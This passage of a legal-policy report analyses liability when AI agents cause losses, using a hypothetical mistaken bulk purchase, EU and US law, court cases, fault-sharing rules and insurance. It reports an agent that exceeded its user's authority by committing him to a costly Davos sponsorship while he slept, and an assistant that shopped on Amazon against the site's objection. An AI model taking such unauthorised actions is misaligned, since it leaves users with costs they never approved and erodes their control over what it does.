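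The directive also allows a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the family shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

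These rules give manufacturers an imperfect incentive to keep good logs. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has, so a manufacturer that kept no logs has none to hand over. The presumption for excessively difficult cases may then help the family, but the family still needs enough evidence to show that a defect was likely.

Autonomy is also less useful as a defence here. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to learn after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after release, but not if the defect came from software or updates it still controlled. The law is less clear when an agent finds another company's agent in a public registry and relies on it. The outside agent counts as a component only if the manufacturer integrated it or allowed someone else to do so, and it is uncertain whether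 a general permission to search for tools is enough.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. It also does not cover financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy without one of these harms.

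In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Businesses could have relied on it too, for any loss that their national law compensates. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own rules therefore still govern claims based on fault.

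### Why the retailer depends on contract

The retailer cannot claim under the revised directive because it is a company. The same claim would fail even if a sole trader brought it, because the loss was purely financial.

Negligence law has a similar gap. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from other work during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. English courts, and most American ones, generally reject negligence claims for this kind of loss, partly because one careless act could otherwise lead to an unlimited number of claims. French law has no such general bar, so the retailer's prospects also depend on which country's law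 applies.

Misleading statements are an important exception. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, and the retailer could argue that S's incomplete offer misled it in the same way. But S could reply that an experienced buyer should check the unit of sale, and S's terms of use might exclude liability for incomplete listings.

| Who the retailer might sue | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
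| The seller | Cancel the sale because of the mistake | The seller probably didn't know about the mistake |
| Company S | Breach of contract or a misleading statement | S's terms, and the retailer's failure to check |
| Company P | Breach of contract, for placing the order without due care | P received "1,000" and no spending limit |
| The supplier of the ordering agent | Breach of contract, because the agent dropped the limit | Its terms may limit damages |
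| The maker of a model used by one of the agents | Negligence | The loss is purely financial, and the maker could not foresee every use |

How much the retailer could recover from P would depend on their contract. Suppose P charges a 1% commission, or $1,200 on this order, and its terms limit damages to that amount. The retailer could win on every point and still recover only about 1.3% of its loss. English courts can strike down some unreasonable limits in standard terms, but they are less willing to do so for a business than for a consumer.

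A better contract could require P to confirm the unit of sale and to buy only with a spending limit. The retailer would then have to prove only that P had skipped these checks and that the checks would have prevented the loss. If the retailer had found P on the open internet and accepted no terms beyond those on P's website, it probably would not have obtained such promises. If S and P are both liable, how to divide the loss between them is a separate question.

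### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most prominent US case about an agent concerns unwanted access rather than a mistaken purchase. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026).

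Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court considered the access unauthorised even if Amazon's customers had allowed it, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

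The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and the court concluded that this was the customers, who used Perplexity's tool from their own computers. It also worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

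The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, so the ruling does not protect developers from liability in general. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that the ruling may shift the risk to users, because Amazon might sue the user if the user is the one accessing the site. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Goldman also expects courts to examine how much a provider does behind the scenes, since a provider that does enough could become legally responsible. Company P, which runs its own checkout agent, would be closer to that position than a company that supplies software for customers to run on their own machines.

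On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers accepted. There was still no final judgment at that point, so the August ruling settles only the early dispute over the order.

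### Should agents be legal persons?

Some people would solve the problem of attribution by making agents legal persons. The law already grants this status to companies, which have no minds of their own. An agent with legal personality could hold money, make contracts in its own name and pay for the harm it causes. A victim could sue it directly, without working out which of several developers and deployers had been careless. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The Law Commission for England and Wales raised legal personality for some AI systems as an option in a 2025 discussion paper.

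The strongest objection to making agents legal persons is that it could protect the companies that profit from them. Suppose P's checkout agent were a legal person with $20,000 of its own and a court ordered it to pay the retailer $90,000. The retailer would lose the other $70,000 unless it could also sue P. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. More than 150 experts opposed electronic personhood in an open letter in 2018, and the European Parliament concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

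It is also hard to say which of an agent's many running copies would be the legal person, and the operator could alter or delete those copies after a claim. A company can restructure or dissolve too, but it has directors, registered accounts and legal procedures for paying creditors first. An agent would need equivalents of all these, and people would have to run them.

Supporters of personhood can reply that the law could require every agent to hold enough money and could keep its owner liable for the rest. Owners would then not be shielded, but most of the reason for personhood would be gone, because a legislature could instead require P to hold $100,000 in reserve for its agent's mistakes, which would protect the retailer at least as well. Personhood might still help explain how two agents can make a contract that no human reviewed, but courts can already treat the agents' messages as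 those of the companies that deployed them.

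## How should the loss be divided when several companies' agents cause it together?

If the retailer wins against both Company S and Company P, the court has to decide how much of the $90,000 each of them pays and how much the retailer bears itself, since its own agent dropped the spending limit. The legal tests for setting these shares mostly assume that people chose which companies would work together. The answer also changes a great deal if one of the companies has no money.

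### When agents choose one another

Under the component-parts doctrine in US product liability law, if a boiler explodes because its assembler fitted a sound valve badly, the claimant has to sue the assembler. The company that sold the valve is not liable unless it took a substantial part in integrating the valve into the boiler's design. Srinivasan argues in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that this doctrine assumes fixed parts chosen in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it is running.

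Suppose the heating agent that let a family's pipes burst had relied on a forecasting agent from a public registry. The forecast was 20°F (about −7°C), but the heating agent read it as 20°C. The forecast was correct, so the forecasting agent's maker has a good defence. The heating agent's developer can reply that it never chose that forecasting agent and so did not assemble anything. Although no settled rule requires it, a court could reasonably answer that the developer built the software that made the choice and could have restricted it to sources that state their units.

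Authorisation is uncertain for the same reason. The retailer authorised its ordering agent to buy stock, but no employee decided to use P's checkout agent. Srinivasan points out that a company may not even know which agents worked on its behalf. California's AB 316 stops each company from blaming its own agent's autonomy, but does not settle how to divide the loss among several companies.

A claimant who can't trace a permission through every handoff between agents can instead look for carelessness in how a company set up its agent. Gabison and Xian (2025) write in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a company that picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts picking other agents, they expect claims to rest on negligent supervision instead. The claimant then has to show that the company should have restricted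 or watched its agent's choices, which is easier than tracing the permission.

A dispute that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026 shows how an agent can exceed the authority its user gave it. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal but did not control the method. Liability for the method should therefore normally fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step, unless the user knowingly gave it general authority to pay. The comparison helps explain why the user should not normally be liable, but Yao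 needs a separate reason to choose between the developer and the deployer, because software, unlike a human contractor, cannot be held liable for its own methods.

Causation is hard to establish when faults overlap, because the "but for" test can then clear everyone. Suppose three agents, each run by a different company, review a payment that needs at least two approvals, and all three carelessly approve it. The payment would still have gone through without any one of those approvals, so on a strict reading none of the companies caused it. No single approval would have been enough by itself either.

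When several companies' agents cause a loss together, English courts can ask whether each company materially contributed to the damage. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by AI, whose equal discharges together push a river over a pollution threshold. Mishcon de Reya notes that courts have mostly used this principle for industrial disease and medical negligence, but that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from it. Where either of two faults would have been enough alone to cause the damage, US courts generally treat both as causes.

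All of this requires evidence of what the agents passed to one another, which Srinivasan considers the central problem. According to Gabison and Xian, courts dislike estimating each provider's contribution even when they have evidence. Courts that cannot separate the causes tend to make each company liable for the whole loss.

### Dividing the $90,000

Suppose a court finds S and P liable and assigns 20% of the fault to the retailer, 50% to S and 30% to P. If S and P can both pay, the retailer bears $18,000 of its loss and recovers the other $72,000. If S is insolvent, the result depends on which liability rule applies.

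| Situation | Retailer bears | S pays | P pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $18,000 | $45,000 | $27,000 |
| S insolvent, several liability | $63,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| S insolvent, joint and several liability | $18,000 | $0 | $72,000 |
| S insolvent, its share reallocated by fault | $36,000 | $0 | $54,000 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the retailer bears the $45,000 that S cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the retailer can collect the full $72,000 from P. P may then claim $45,000 from S but will recover nothing.

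The third rule divides S's share between the other two in proportion to their own fault, 20 to 30. The retailer takes on 20/50 of $45,000, or $18,000, and P takes on the other $27,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a US case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the court refused to split an insolvent party's share equally and instead raised the remaining shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. An equal split would have left the retailer with $40,500 in total and P with $49,500.

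Reallocation seems the fairest of the three for this purchase. The retailer's agent found both P and S, so P had no say in the use of S, and it is hard to justify making P carry the whole risk of S's insolvency. But the retailer was the least at fault, and several liability would leave it with 70% of the loss. Reallocation also protects strangers who did nothing wrong. If two companies' agents injure a stranger and one company is insolvent, the stranger's share of the fault is zero, so the solvent company pays for the whole loss, as it would under joint and several liability.

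These rules differ among US states. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Neither S nor P reaches that threshold, so the retailer would again bear $63,000. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, the retailer's 20% share of the fault would prevent it from recovering anything, even from a solvent defendant.

Recent laws on AI also take different approaches. Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination claims over certain automated decisions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

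### Where blame for the agent goes

Someone still has to choose the percentages, and people may want to put some of the blame on the software. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one about lost business data. At first they could assign fault to the AI system, and 36% did so in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

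In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, removing the AI moved some of its share to the person using it or to the victim instead of to the company that deployed it. Part of this shift was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion. After the researchers allowed for that, 26 of 95 verdicts still shifted blame towards the user or the victim. One participant had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell to 30%. On a $90,000 loss, the victim would bear another $13,500.

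Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly should be jointly and severally liable. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which normally use several liability, already make a similar exception for pollution. An exception for AI would protect a victim when blame moves to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 verdicts.

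The participants answered alone and online, whereas real jurors deliberate, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The study offers some reassurance that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay for everyone. Telling participants about rules with such thresholds rarely led them to cross one. Of their 258 verdicts, 10 changed sides, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not heard about the thresholds.

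### Whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists usually ask which division would prevent the most harm for the least money. Suppose a mix-up over units happens once in 1,000 orders and costs $90,000 each time, an average of $90 per order. S could state the unit of sale in every offer for 10 cents an order, which would prevent 80% of the mix-ups. P could ask about the unit before paying, which would catch the rest but cost $2 an order in delays and staff time. An employee of the retailer could check every listing by hand for $5 an order.

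S's precaution saves $72 for 10 cents, so S should bear most of the loss. If the retailer bore it all, the retailer would pay for the $5 check and S might never make the 10-cent fix. But making S bear it all isn't ideal either, because mix-ups still cost $18 an order on average after S's fix, and P could prevent them by asking a question that costs $2. P has no reason to ask unless it expects to bear some of the loss. It would save money by asking if it had to bear 30% of the remaining loss, or $5.40 an order, but not if it had to bear only 10%, or $1.80. Darapaneni and colleagues draw from Steven Shavell's work on accident law the general lesson that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to take too little care.

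Some scholarship supports putting the main burden on the companies that develop AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users or operators. Gabison and Xian explain that users may be unable to spot or fix a defect. But developers cannot anticipate every use, and in the purchase the three obvious precautions were for S, P and the retailer to take. The developer of a model could perhaps train it to ask about ambiguous quantities, which would help every company that used it.

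It may be unclear who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, because that depends on which agents happened to meet. S's 10-cent field is worthless if P's agent ignores it, and neither company knew about the other in advance. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end. Replaying the purchase could show which changes would have prevented the loss, but not what each precaution would have cost beforehand across thousands of other orders.

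Ronald Coase argued that the starting rule matters less if the parties can bargain, because they will move the risk to whoever can handle it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian accept this for AI, provided that legislators and courts first make clear who is liable when there is no contract. But bargaining takes time, and the retailer's whole purchase took less than a minute. When agents meet only once, the default rule will usually stand. A rule that leaves every commercial participant with some exposure is therefore safer than one that depends on identifying the best participant to bear the loss.

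Another possibility is to treat the group as a single entity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) models this on corporate law, which holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. This approach could suit a marketplace that has an operator and a common fund. It would not help the retailer if its agent had found S and P on the open internet, since the three companies had no shared money or management.

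### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | Incentive to take care | Effect on how much companies use agents | Evidence the claimant needs | Can the defendant pay? | Small and open-source developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer or deployer | Strong for that company, weak for sub-agents' companies | Fewer handoffs to unknown agents | Which agent was in charge | Depends on one company | Severe if it targets developers |
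| Inference against whoever failed to keep logs | Strong for record-keeping, indirect for safety | Little change | That a required log is missing | No help | Falls mostly on whoever runs the agent |
| Strict liability | Strong for defendants | Less use where the benefits are small | Cause, but not carelessness | No help without insurance | Heavy unless the law exempts them |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on premiums and deductibles | Less use where premiums are high | Least, if the insurer pays first | Yes, up to the policy limit | Some may find no insurer |
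| Contract | Strong if the parties negotiate | More repeat business with known partners | Whatever the contract specifies | Depends on deposits or insurance | Large companies may dictate terms |

Srinivasan suggests a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This is one option for legislators, alongside joint and several liability and division by fault. It would let a third party harmed by a chain of agents know whom to sue. In the retailer's case, the orchestrator is the ordering agent, so the company that supplied it would be presumed primarily responsible, even though it had nothing to do with the missing case size. If the presumption applied to the deployer instead, it would fall on the retailer itself.

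Gabison and Xian object that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. The presumption would therefore work only if the orchestrator's company could recover money from the others. For open-source software, it makes more sense to apply the presumption to the deployer, because a volunteer who publishes an orchestrator's code does not choose its tasks and probably could not pay for a large loss.

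Yao proposes that whoever controls an agent's logging should have to preserve records that reveal tampering. If the records are missing, a court could presume that they would have counted against that company, or require it to prove it was not at fault. If S had kept no record of the seller's listing, for instance, the court could presume that the search agent had dropped the case size, and S would have to show that the listing never contained it.

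The inference has to be harsh enough that a company doesn't gain by losing its logs. Suppose S's logs would have shown that it was 80% at fault, which would cost it $72,000, and the court assigns 50% when there are no logs. S would then save $27,000 by losing them. The rule must also state clearly what to record and for how long, or it would punish companies that delete data because privacy law requires them to. Srinivasan wants regulators to specify the minimum: which agent acted at each handoff, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. With those conditions, this is probably the easiest of the five proposals to defend, because it costs careful companies little and makes every other rule easier to apply, although it doesn't help when a defendant has no money.

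Strict liability makes a company pay for losses whether or not it was careless. It encourages care and also affects how much companies use agents. If even a careful checkout agent causes an average of $3 in losses per order, other people bear those losses under a negligence rule, and P has no reason to handle fewer orders. Under strict liability, P would stop accepting orders that earned it less than $3.

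Gabison and Xian think that courts might treat multi-agent systems that harm outsiders too often as a risky activity and apply strict liability. Courts might also reach nearly the same result by deciding that an accident "speaks for itself", which lets them infer carelessness from the harm. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can more readily infer carelessness. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. That works because everyone knows the rule about red lights, but there is no equally obvious rule about who should confirm a unit of sale.

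Some proposals confine strict liability to particular cases. Yao would impose it on developers when an agent comes to pursue an aim that no person gave it. The purchase would not qualify, because every step served the retailer's goal of buying stock. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* refers to a proposal for strict but limited liability for developers alone in a narrow set of catastrophes, which would not help the retailer either. Strict liability also leaves open how S and P should divide a loss for which both are liable. The EU directive lets whichever company paid the victim recover from the others, but it also allows a manufacturer to agree not to claim against a small firm whose software it uses.

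With compulsory insurance, the victim would not have to wait for that argument to finish. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a model in which every agent carries liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The UK's 2018 law on automated vehicles adopted the same order of payment. If S had carried $45,000 of suitable cover, the retailer would have received its $72,000 under every rule in the earlier table, without any dispute over insolvency.

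A drawback of insurance is moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else pays. Insurers can reduce it by charging more for agents without spending limits and by making policyholders pay part of each loss. A person running an open-source agent on a home computer would probably have to buy the policy themselves, and that would be hard to enforce.

Contracts can combine the other proposals. The retailer could require S and P to keep logs, carry insurance and accept fixed shares of any loss. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle most of the risk between themselves in this way. But S and P each dealt with the retailer and had no contract with each other, so P could not have required S to promise to reimburse it. A marketplace could include such a promise in its common terms.

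Contracts also do not bind outsiders. A family whose pipes burst never agreed to how the heating agent's developer and the forecaster would divide the loss. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the UK taskforce did not settle how a contract dividing risk among several agents' companies affects their negligence liability to outsiders. It makes most sense for companies to divide losses among themselves by contract, and for the law to let an outsider collect in full from any commercial deployer that was at fault. The deployers could then work out their shares using logs that they were all required to keep.

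### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and many are becoming less willing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the risk from agents currently falls under older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers did not price this risk, and a customer may not learn whether the policy applies until after a loss.

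In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, made three optional exclusions available to US insurers for harm arising out of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08, whose wording appears in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

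The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. Any agent built on a language model would fit this definition. Trout and colleagues point out that it puts a chatbot that only answers questions in the same category as an agent that spends money.

These exclusions would not have changed the outcome for the retailer, because its loss was purely financial and the forms deal with other kinds of harm. P would more likely turn to its errors and omissions policy, which covers a business for mistakes in its professional services. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion for those policies, and for policies that protect directors, that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. With that clause in its policy, P would probably have to pay out of its own funds.

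It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have submitted, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval only permits an insurer to use a form. The co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Joe Lam, Verisk's vice president of liability, did not know how many had done so. Lam defended exclusions, saying that without them insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. A lawyer quoted in the same article expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk, since customers could reject a policy that excludes something they use every day.

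Insurers have also introduced policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. That would be ample for the retailer's order, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. Testudo's policy covers financial loss that a third party suffers because of errors in an AI system's output, which is the kind of loss the retailer suffered. But the policy is meant for companies that use other firms' AI, and Testudo does not yet insure those that sell AI as a service, so S and P probably could not buy it. The retailer could buy it, but it would not cover the retailer's own loss.

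Insurers are also wary of receiving many claims at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, so one faulty update could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. They concede that without good logs it is often impossible to tell such a failure from a mistake in how the customer set up its agent. If P's insurer used this exclusion, the retailer's claim might depend on whether the checkout agent misread "1,000" because of the model or because of P's instructions to it.
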